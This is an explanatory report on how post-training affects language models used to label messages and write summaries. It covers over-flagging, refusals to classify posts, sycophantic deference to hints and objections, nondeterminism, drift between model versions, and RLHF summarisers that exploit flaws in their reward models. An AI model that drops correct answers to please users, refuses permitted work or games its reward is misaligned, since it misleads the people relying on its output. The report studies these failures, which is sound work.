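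Part of this overreaction comes from the general sharpening of probabilities, because the post-trained models' log-odds also varied much more from text to text. Relative to that variation, the stated share had more influence after post-training in five of the six models with the original wording, but in only one of the three that Laubrock retested with the human share named first. The wording also changed the size of the shift, which for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B was 10.65 when the sentence named the AI share first and 5.61 when it named the human share first. Laubrock compared only base and final models here, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The firm would do better to leave the share out of the prompt and recalibrate on a random sample of labelled messages, which already reflects how common complaints are.

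### Over-flagging, missed cases and refusals

Current commercial models can flag far more comments as toxic than people do. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared model labels with crowd ratings of news comments. The crowd rated 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27%.

A lower threshold for flagging would explain the higher totals, but Yue and Vance also found that the models tended to flag harmless comments containing "you". Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with at least four. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. When Yue and Vance raised the threshold so that each of seven models flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, non-toxic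 comments with four or more second-person words were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none. All seven were finished chat models, so the results can't show whether preference training, or any post-training, caused this.

Chat models can also be too lenient. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models labelling Bengali social media posts missed 79.9% of the posts that human annotators had marked as hateful and 75% of those marked as sarcastic, choosing fallback labels such as "No", "Neutral" or "Other" instead. These figures rest on only 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic posts, and again there is no base model for comparison.

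Errors can also concentrate in one topic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that models over-flagged TikTok comments about border control. That topic accounted for only about 3% of the disagreements between human and model labels, so the problem would barely affect an overall accuracy score, but it would matter a great deal to someone studying debates about the border.

Sometimes the model gives no label. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 often refused to classify posts combining text and images, including posts that used hateful symbols to condemn them. The paper's method, which presents the task as judging a post instead of generating text about it, reduced the refusals to 77, or 6.54%. Refusals bias a count if they are more common for one class. If 100 of the forum's 1,000 comments are hateful, and the model refuses to label 30 of those and 9 of the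 harmless ones, dropping the refusals lowers the measured share of hateful comments from 10% to 7.3%, even if every remaining label is right.

One experiment isolates the effect of preference training on how a model responds to unsafe prompts. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) trained a model to handle toxic prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. SFT alone brought most of the safety gains. Adding DPO or KTO, a related method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, reduced toxic output further but also raised the false-positive rate, to 30.6% in one KTO version. So preference training can make a model more cautious about harmless text, at least when the preference data are about safety. The experiment did not test how far this caution carries over to labelling comments.

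### Losing the annotators' disagreement

People often disagree about whether a comment is hateful, and a researcher may want to measure how much. If three of five annotators call a comment hateful but a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.97, the probability does not reflect the annotators' disagreement, as in preference collapse.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online comments, and ratings of chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models, which they call RLHF models, with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which they call RLVR models. On the most contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved the match in 70% of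 comparisons.

The comparison has no base models, so it doesn't measure the effect of preference training. It also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of RLVR, because four of the five reasoning models were "distilled" versions, which DeepSeek produced by SFT on R1's written reasoning.

Ni and colleagues also found a way to recover some of the disagreement. They asked the model what share of annotators would choose a label, instead of sampling its own label ten times and counting. On contested items, the model's direct estimates matched the human split better in 98% of comparisons. Sampling was usually better for predicting the majority label, so the best method depends on whether the researcher needs the split or the majority label.

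*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict human behaviour. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, but the average difference was small (an effect size of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models). The drop occurred with all the major kinds of post-training, so it isn't specific to preference training.

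Post-training sometimes improves the match between a model's answers and people's. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared OLMo 2 7B with people's survey answers at every stage from the base model to RLVR. The match improved with post-training on the World Values Survey but fell on two other surveys, where recalibrating the probabilities helped the post-trained models most. The paper suggests that the training data happened to resemble the views of some populations more than others. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training helps on many tasks with a single correct answer but can hurt on those that require a range of answers. Post-training may therefore do no harm when a firm only needs the majority label.

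### Political leanings

The clearest evidence that post-training shifts models politically comes from questionnaires. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave questions from a large American election survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The base models were near the political centre, partly because they answered inconsistently, with a nearly even mix of conservative and liberal answers. The tuned versions were close to the average strong Democrat. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models near neutral and instruction-tuned ones further left. Neither comparison separates the effects of preference training from those of SFT.

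The evidence of political bias is weaker for labels than for survey answers, and a model that answers a survey like a Democrat may still label a conservative article correctly. A review, *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), cites work by Hernandes and Corsi in which GPT-4 rated news sources slightly to the left of where people rated them. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared expert and model labels for the ideology of news articles. An article's tone towards its topic affected the labels of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B more than it affected the experts' labels. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini often brought the effect back towards the experts' level, so further training can reduce the problem. These comparisons didn't include base models, so they don't show whether post-training caused the differences.

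Post-training can also make models avoid taking a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions, the share of neutral responses rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Developers may well want this neutrality in conversation, but in a labelling task it could fill the "neutral" category with posts that clearly take a position. The comparison again covers post-training as a whole, not RLHF alone.

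### When the prompt hints at the expected label

A prompt such as "I think this is a complaint. Which label fits?" invites sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such hints in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, using the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

They separated how strongly a hint moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer. For the model's own answer *a* and the hinted answer *b*,

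$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap without the hint} - \text{gap with the hint}$$

and the hinted answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives "other" 80% and "complaint" 20%, a gap of 1.39. A hint with a push of 2 reverses the label and leaves "other" at 35%. If post-training has sharpened the probabilities to 97% and 3%, the gap is 3.48, and the same push leaves "other" at 81%. The second model changes its label less often, but the hint moves it just as much.

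Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already deferred to hints, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Post-training therefore did not create this tendency, but it changed the strength of the effect and made the models firmer in their own answers. The final reinforcement learning stage may strengthen the tendency. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that this stage increased the influence of hinted answers in two public training pipelines. They also found that the attention heads (the network components that bring in information from earlier text) responsible for following hints already existed after pretraining.

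Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, isolated the preference stage in three model families. They measured, among other things, how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinion and how often it abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it.

| Measure | Model | Base | SFT | DPO or similar | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
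| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Post-training made all three models more likely to echo opinions and less likely to give up a correct answer. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The nine comparisons included a third measure of sycophancy. After SFT, OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions came at the final RLVR stage.

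*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found instead that sycophantic agreement in the same OLMo 3 model more than doubled at the DPO stage. The two papers must be measuring different things, since a rate of 79.6% can't double. The second paper also reports retraining the model on parts of the preference data, one of which produced more sycophancy than the full dataset. The student model's sycophancy depended on the sycophancy of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers. DPO can therefore pass on sycophancy from those models, even through answers on neutral topics, but how much it adds depends on the data and the test.

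The firm's simplest precaution is to keep expected labels and colleagues' opinions out of the prompt. It should also avoid checking a label by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." When Yao and colleagues did this, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model. Yang and colleagues found base models much easier to sway, perhaps because their users' objections included arguments and citations. But even their post-trained models abandoned correct answers at least 42% of the time, so a change of label after an objection is poor evidence that the first label was wrong.

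## Whether labels stay the same across repeats, wordings and model versions

A label can also change when nobody has objected to it. The firm might send the same message on two days and get "complaint" the first time and "other" the second. If the request was identical, the cause could be random sampling or the provider's servers. If someone edited the instruction or the provider updated the model in between, that change could be the cause. Each cause needs a different remedy, and preference training doesn't affect them all in the same way.

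### Random sampling

At any temperature above zero, the sampling routine draws the label at random. When the allowed labels have probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that two runs agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model assigns two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, two independent samples will agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). At 0.9 and 0.1, they will agree 82% of the time. Preference training often sharpens a model's probabilities like this, so a chat model can be much more consistent than its base model without being any better at the task.

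Suppose 60% of a set of messages are complaints and the model favours "complaint" for every message. Its top label is right 60% of the time, whether that label has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Sampled labels are right 52% of the time at 0.6 and 58% at 0.9, because sampling picks the top label more often at 0.9. Sharpening the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore raises agreement between repeats by 30 points and the accuracy of sampled labels by 6. If only 40% of the messages were complaints, the same sharpening would still raise agreement by 30 points, but it would lower the accuracy of sampled labels from 48% to 42%.

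Lowering the temperature also concentrates probability on the most likely answers. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which tested language models on judgements about trust, ran each request five times at several temperatures. Lower temperatures gave more consistent answers, but accuracy had no clear relationship with temperature.

The firm could also run each message several times and take the majority label. If the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two separate three-run votes agree 95% of the time. At 0.6 and 0.4, two eleven-run votes agree only 63% of the time. Voting therefore helps least on ambiguous messages, whose labels vary most between runs. If a model gives its label immediately, a single run at temperature zero produces the most probable label without voting. Voting makes more sense for a reasoning model, because its label depends on the reasoning it writes in each run.

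### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so identical requests should in theory produce identical text. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested this on five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy varied by 5% to 15% between runs. These are GPT-4o's results with worked examples in the prompt:

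| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The answers were much more stable than the text around them, and agreement tended to be lower when the outputs were longer.

Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause, because they had no access to the providers' servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then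 adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model's logits come from many such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The routines that do the arithmetic split the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

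Identical requests can produce different outputs because the model processes them in batches with other users' requests, which a user can't control. The calculation is repeatable for a fixed batch. Many engineers had attributed the variation to graphics processors finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got exactly the same result each time.

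In Thinking Machines' main experiment, the open-weight model Qwen3 235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in every text. At the next token, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model.

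A one-token label can differ between repeats only at that token, and only if the top labels are nearly tied. If two labels have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, their logits differ by 1.39, and rounding is very unlikely to reverse their order. A model that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens before its label, and a change in any of them could alter the reasoning that follows. If the firm cares most about repeatability, it should ask for the label first and keep the output short.

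A firm that runs an open-weight model itself can reduce this variation further than customers of a commercial provider, who can't change its servers. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, the results were the same every time. Human feedback doesn't cause this kind of variation, since a base model on the same server would be subject to the same rounding.

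### Scoring agreement when one label is rare

If 7% of messages are complaints, two classifiers that each pick 7% of the messages at random will agree on 87% of them, mostly by both choosing "other". Researchers who compare human coders therefore use measures that correct for chance. One of the most common is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement that chance would produce. If two runs of the firm's model each label 7% of the messages as complaints but disagree on 6% of all messages, they agree 94% of the time. Chance would produce 13% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.13, or about 0.54. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

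Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, turned this practice into a procedure for classifiers with two labels. They recommend calculating alpha and four similar measures, because each defines chance agreement differently. The number of texts needed is

$$n = \frac{z^2 C}{E^2}$$

where *z* reflects the confidence level, *E* is the acceptable margin of error, and *C* depends on the measure, the number of labels and the number of runs. At 90% confidence and a margin of 0.10, *n* is about 271 × *C*. They also calculate simple agreement twice, once without invalid answers and once counting them as disagreements. A model that often refuses or invents a third label can look reliable on the first calculation and unreliable on the second.

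Megahed and colleagues had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, five times each. Depending on the model, all five labels agreed for 90% to 98% of the articles, and 76% to 88% of the labels matched those of a commercial news service. But when the researchers used the labels to predict how the market moved, no model did better than chance.

### Changing the wording

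Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, warned early on that rewording an instruction can change the labels. He had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort 234 German website texts into news and not news, using ten instructions with the same basic meaning, two temperatures and ten repeats of each combination. With the same instruction and a temperature of 0.25, repeated runs had an alpha above 0.9. Alpha was no higher than 0.6 between an instruction that used "classify" and one that used "rate".

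Taking the majority label of ten runs barely reduced the difference between wordings, because voting removes only the randomness within each wording. Single runs had an average alpha of 0.43 across all 45 pairs of instructions. The "classify" and "rate" instructions both asked for a score from 0 to 1, so the word "rate" may have led to more scores between the two ends. The model is long out of date, and Reiss didn't check which wording gave the more accurate labels.

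*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) automates this kind of check with a Prompt Stability Score. The user supplies a prompt and a sample of texts. The software runs the prompt several times, treats each run as a human coder, and measures agreement between the runs to get the within-prompt score. It then writes paraphrases of the prompt, labels the same texts with each one, and measures agreement between the paraphrases in the same way to get the between-prompt score. Both scores can use a reliability measure such as alpha.

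If the first score is high and the second is low, the labels are repeatable but sensitive to wording. If several models score low on the same task, the category itself may be badly defined. Barrie and colleagues suggest that a high score is some evidence that the labels measure what the researcher intended, though they concede that a model can be consistently wrong. The results on market movements make this evidence seem weak.

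GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was also sensitive to wording in a much larger test. Researchers had it label the same 100,000 Spanish comments about four Latin American presidents as positive, negative or neutral with each of ten prompts. The totals differed significantly between almost every pair of prompts, but with so many comments, a difference of half a percentage point is enough for statistical significance. Label changes can also cancel out in the totals, so the totals don't show how many comments got a new label. Some answers mixed two categories or came in a language other than Spanish, which would cause problems for any script that expects one of three words.

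When a model answers a yes-or-no question, it can favour one of the two words, or whichever option comes first or last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured these biases in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked about moral dilemmas in opposite forms, such as whether the model approved or opposed an action, and switched the order of "yes" and "no". A consistent model should reverse its answer when the question is reversed. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, made up of −0.70 from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards whichever option came last.

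Reversing the question can miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. These figures come from moral dilemmas and may not carry over to customer messages. The firm can easily ask for "complaint" or "other" instead of asking "Is this a complaint?", and test a sample with the labels in the opposite order.

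Choices such as the prompt's wording and the model can change a study's conclusions. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that such choices shifted the results of business research tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points. They warn that a researcher could keep trying prompts until one gives the desired result. To prevent this, the researcher can choose several wordings and models in advance, combine their labels by a fixed rule, and report how much the labels differ.

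### Does post-training increase sensitivity to wording?

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2 Chat 7B was more sensitive to paraphrase than its base model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all the chat models it compared were less sensitive than their base models. The two papers measure different things, so both results can be right.

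Cox and colleagues used open questions. They sampled twelve answers to each question, spread over several paraphrases, and converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. They then split the variance of those vectors into the part within paraphrases, *U<sub>a</sub>*, and the part between them, *U<sub>e</sub>*. Their measure is essentially the share that comes from paraphrasing:

$$\rho = \frac{U_e}{U_e + U_a}$$

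With two paraphrases and six answers to each, random sampling alone would give a score of about 0.17. The base model scored 0.34 on TriviaQA and the chat model scored 0.38. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they scored 0.26 and 0.32. The chat model's score was higher in all eight comparisons.

Qin and colleagues looked inside the decision. For a multiple-choice question, they hid different combinations of words and recorded how the log-odds of the correct answer changed. From this they calculated how much each word or group of words contributed to the answer. They then altered the prompt's formatting, such as its capital letters and separators, and compared the contributions before and after. For a contribution *a* that becomes *b*, the relative change is

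$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}$$

which runs from 0 for no change to 2 for the largest possible one. They averaged this over the important contributions, after rescaling each set of contributions to a common range. The 50 open-weight models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so even the steadiest reacted strongly to trivial changes. Many contributions changed while the final answer stayed the same. The difference between chat and base models also held on a more varied dataset with real paraphrases, so the type of rewording can't be the whole explanation for the conflict with Cox and colleagues.

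Sharpening can explain part of it. Suppose one wording gives "complaint" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. The average variance within a wording is 0.24 and the variance between them is 0.01, so wording accounts for 4% of the total. Sharpening the probabilities by a power of 2.5, as in the earlier example, changes them to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises the share due to wording to 22%.

This sharpening wouldn't change the measure used by Qin and colleagues. With two possible answers, it multiplies every log-odds value by 2.5, and the rescaling removes the multiplier. A chat model could therefore score higher on the first measure because its probabilities are sharper, and lower on the second because it uses the words in the question more steadily. At temperature zero, the sharpening in this example changes neither label.

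The formula used by Cox and colleagues may also exaggerate the difference. To avoid dividing zero by zero, they add a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. A question whose twelve answers are all identical therefore scores 0.5, even though the answers are perfectly consistent. A chat model with sharper probabilities will probably have more such questions. If the published scores are averages over questions, each of these counts as 0.5, whereas a model indifferent to wording should score about 0.17. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, such a model also scores 0.5, so the distortion should disappear. In that setting, the chat and base models differed by only about one percentage point.

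They also tested how well the spread of a model's answers predicted its errors on TriviaQA. When they used six paraphrases instead of repeating one wording twelve times, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat model, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model. For the same number of requests, a firm may learn more about doubtful labels by varying the wording than by repeating it.

Neither paper isolates the effect of preference training. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with both SFT and RLHF. Qin and colleagues credit SFT with the greater stability, but many released chat models have had preference training as well. A direct test would count how many labels change under paraphrase at each public checkpoint. Until someone does that, the firm can put worked examples in its prompts, which made every model Qin and colleagues tested less sensitive. For most models, the first example helped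 the most.

### When the provider changes the model

A firm can usually request a commercial model by a general name, or alias, which refers to whichever version the provider currently chooses. The model can therefore change while the firm's script stays the same. Requesting a specific snapshot prevents this, but providers eventually retire old snapshots and firms have to move to newer ones.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made the best-known early comparison, testing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their most striking result, cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), was that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that a reply fails this measure if the model puts formatting or an explanation around the code, even if the code is correct. The result shows a large change in behaviour, which would break a script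 that expected bare code, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Similarly, a classifier that starts writing "Label: complaint" instead of "complaint" could seem less accurate even though it chose the same label.

Comparisons between versions also need a baseline for ordinary variation. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues reported that the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they repeated their questions. If 5% of a firm's labels differ between two versions, the firm can't attribute the differences to the update until it knows how many labels change when it reruns the old version.

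In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more agreeable to users of ChatGPT. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts that OpenAI traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signals of user approval, and reversed it within four days. This is a documented case of feedback changing a model already in wide use, and the change matches the theory that rewarding approval makes agreeable answers more likely. The complaints were about conversations, so we can't tell from them how many labels would have changed. Labels would probably have changed most often when the prompt mentioned an expected label.

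The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they were using, and researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Chishti and colleagues saw a smaller change when they used Claude Sonnet 4 through its website. A database function it wrote passed all their tests one day but failed one the next day. They suspect a change in the provider's software, but a single failure could also result from ordinary sampling.

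Software faults can change a model's labels, as a new version can. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on three bugs in August 2025, none of which involved retraining. One misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Even a snapshot may not hold constant everything that affects a label. OpenAI's interface can return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these over two months for six model names. None of the names, including those of dated snapshots, had a configuration stable enough for the name to identify one fixed system. The firm should therefore record the date of each run as well as the snapshot's name. A new fingerprint doesn't mean that any labels have changed, since the provider may only have updated its servers.

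### Keeping a frozen audit set

The firm can detect all these changes by keeping a fixed set of messages with trusted labels and running the model on them again from time to time. In *OLAF*, Imran and Zaman (2026) propose using 50 to 100 cases, labelled by at least two experts who agree well with each other. Whenever the model version, prompt or settings change, the researcher has the model label the set again, then checks whether its chance-corrected agreement with the experts or the share of cases given each label has changed. Imran and Zaman haven't yet tested this proposal.

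A set of 100 is enough to reveal a large change. If an update alters 3% of labels, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will be in the set. It is too small for measuring accuracy precisely, because a result of 88% would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Suppose the firm uses 400 messages and two labels, and compares an old snapshot with its replacement:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
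|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 336 | 16 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 28 |

Accuracy has risen from 88% to 89%, which looks harmless. But 36 labels have changed, or 9% of the set. *RADE* (2026) defines this share as a measure of drift:

$$D = P\big(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

where *g*(*x*) is the system's output for case *x*. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since some changes are corrections, but it shows which cases someone should read. Here, 20 changes are corrections and 16 are new errors, a difference that could easily be chance. If the old version changes 8 of its own labels when the firm reruns it, then sampling and server effects could account for roughly a fifth of the 36.

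If the 16 new errors are all sarcastic complaints, the new version has lost an ability, and the loss doesn't show in the overall accuracy. Chishti and colleagues therefore recommend grouping the test cases by the kind of harm an error would cause, setting a minimum score for each group in advance, and holding back the update if any group falls below its minimum. They ran each of their own test prompts three to five times because some outputs passed on one run and failed on the next.

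A random sample of 400 messages would contain only about 28 complaints. The firm should add more complaints and report the results for complaints and other messages separately. It should also check how many labels clear its 0.90 confidence threshold, because a temperature fitted to the old version may not suit the new one. If it rewrites the prompt until the audit set gives good results, it will need new cases to find out whether the prompt has really improved.

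A fixed set of test cases can't represent messages about products launched after the firm chose the cases. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set as well as the fixed one. If accuracy is steady on the old messages but falls on recent ones, the cause is probably a change in the customers' messages rather than in the model.

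## What preference training rewards in a summary

A fixed audit set works for labels because each label is either right or wrong, but summaries are harder to score this way because a text has many acceptable ones. Two years before InstructGPT, researchers at OpenAI instead asked people which of two summaries they preferred, and used RLHF to train a summariser on their choices.

### RLHF on Reddit posts

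In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. About two thirds of the posts were questions about relationships. The researchers fine-tuned models to imitate the summaries, hired raters to compare nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and used the raters' choices for RLHF, with PPO and a β of 0.05.

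Raters preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own in 61% of comparisons. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size in 43%. The supervised model was at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers spent thousands of hours of rater time on comparisons and could not spend as much on better example summaries to train it on.

Length was another possible explanation. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can hold more information. To remove this advantage, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. In symbols, for summaries by models *A* and *B*,

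$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}\right)$$

where *q* is a model's quality and γ is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term. This lowered the RLHF models' win rates by about 5 points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still beat the posters' summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

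Raters also scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models' biggest gain over the supervised ones was in coverage, but they did better on all four measures, so accuracy improved along with approval in this experiment.

One reason may be that supervised training penalises a made-up fact no more than an unusual synonym. The summaries it imitates can also be wrong. The researchers looked at 20 news articles where raters had much preferred the opening three sentences to the news site's own highlights, and found that in 10 of them the highlights contained information missing from the article. A model trained to imitate those highlights would learn to add facts, whereas raters who had read the article marked the highlights down.

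### Optimising too hard

A reward model's scores are reliable only for summaries similar to those people compared. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. With light optimisation, raters liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' preference fell, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

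A mild form of optimisation is to sample *N* summaries from the supervised model and keep the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence from the supervised model is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 3.2 for the best of 64 summaries. The final 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model had a divergence of 14. At 250, the summaries were garbled. For a post about a broken fridge, one began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Similar phrases about a compromise appeared in summaries of unrelated posts about a roommate's rent and a new employee. The training seems to have found wording that raised the reward whatever the post was about.

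Stiennon and colleagues found several small errors in their reward models that are hard to spot. They had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often other people and the reward models preferred the edited version. When the edited version was longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time. When it was shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 66% of the time (63% according to the paper's main text).

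In 42% of cases, the same reward model scored a post's title higher when it appeared twice in a row than when it appeared once. The smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. It had probably learned this from the many posts that do ask for advice. The reward models did respond to content, however. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

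### What a rater can miss

A rater who skims the source can tell whether a summary is clear and sounds complete, but may not notice a mistake. Suppose raters compare a plain, accurate summary with a fuller one that contains a mistake. Raters who check the source choose the accurate summary 90% of the time, and raters who skip the check choose it 30% of the time. If half of the raters check, the accurate summary wins 60% of comparisons. If a quarter check, it wins 45%, and a reward model fitted to these choices will give the mistaken summary a higher score. With β at 0.05, optimal RLHF training would then multiply the model's odds of producing the mistaken summary rather than the accurate one by about 55.

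Stiennon and colleagues took care to avoid a problem from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, in which raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. They paid raters by the hour, trained them, and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post. On one set of comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

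Careful raters may still prefer an inaccurate summary if it is better in other ways. The instructions ranked accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. In one post, a woman whose mother had left her described her anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't mentioned. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four of seven raters chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how common such choices were.

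### Lists, length and vague language

Long answers often get higher rewards than short ones, but they may also be better. To separate the effect of a feature such as length from that of quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions are rewrites, GPT-4o's general rewriting habits should affect them equally, so the difference in reward is a reasonable estimate of the feature's effect.

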